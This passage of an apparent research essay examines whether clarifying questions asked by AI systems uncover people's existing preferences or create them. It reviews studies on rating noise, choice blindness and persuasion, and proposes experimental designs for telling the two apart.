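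A changed answer can also be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which someone gave the same AI response clearly different ratings on different occasions. It judges that 57% involved content about which nobody would have a real preference, such as a reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. It classes another 32% as constructed preferences. In one such case, the ratings were 87 and 54 for a neutral answer, about whether Kanye West is a good role model, that could seem either balanced or evasive. The ratings alone don't separate the two groups, so the paper classifies them by content.

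*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) took precautions against such confusion. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and saw six of these comparisons repeatedly over five sessions. The researchers randomized the order of the patients and of the facts about them each time, and excluded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. These steps make it less likely that layout or carelessness explains a consistent change. But news, conversations with friends and other experiences between sessions could also change people's answers, so a study of clarifying questions would need a comparison group that waits just as long without hearing the question.

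Nor does a stable answer prove that someone had the preference before being asked, since people may remember their first answer and want to be consistent.

### Letting people answer in their own words

Researchers can have people describe what they want in their own words before asking anything specific. If the Saturday user writes "maybe see a friend" at this stage, the later question about company didn't give them the idea. Open answers also let people go beyond the options in a question. Someone asked to choose between a hike and an exhibition could say they'd rather swim.

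The method is less informative when the first description doesn't mention the friend. Bond and colleagues found that people leave out many of their own objectives, so the user may have had the friend in mind but not thought to write it down. Writing the description can also lead people to work out what they want, so it may not show what they wanted beforehand. Researchers could estimate this effect by having only a random half of the participants write a first description.

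People's explanations of a preference are weak evidence of where it came from. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped the responses, so the next page showed the rejected one as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

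### Showing people the other path

The most direct approach is to show people where the other question would have led. Users who settled on the museum would see the picnic plan and the conversation behind it, and those who settled on the picnic would see the museum plan and its conversation. Each could keep their plan, switch, or say that both are fine. If nearly everyone chose the picnic, that would suggest a shared preference that the museum question had failed to bring out. If each group kept its own plan, that would fit the idea that the conversation constructed their preferences, but people may also stick with a plan because it is already theirs. Asking how much they would mind switching might help separate strong preferences from habit.

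Seeing the other plan could create a new preference, as a question can. Someone might not have missed their friend until they read about the picnic. Researchers could show the other plan to only half of each group and ask everyone again later, to measure how much seeing it changed people's preferences.

Salvi and colleagues came close to this design when they revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider. But the alternative they offered was a dollar, not the book the reader would have found without the persuasion. Someone might prefer the promoted thriller to a dollar and still like it less than the history book they would otherwise have picked.

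Wu's results also suggest caution when people endorse a choice that a researcher tells them was theirs. The effect may be weaker for plans that matter to them, since people easily forget a comparison of two short chatbot texts, but most would notice if their planned museum visit had been replaced with a picnic. The effect also casts some doubt on the 92% agreement in *PRISM-X*, where people saw their old description before saying whether it still fitted. A harder test would have them write a new description before seeing the old one.

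None of these studies randomly assigned people different clarifying questions, showed them the plan that the other question led to, and asked them again after a delay. Simulated users can't replace people in this experiment. A CoShop user, for example, always ends up wanting what the target product has because Saracay and colleagues wrote that rule into the simulator, so the experiment would only reproduce the rule.
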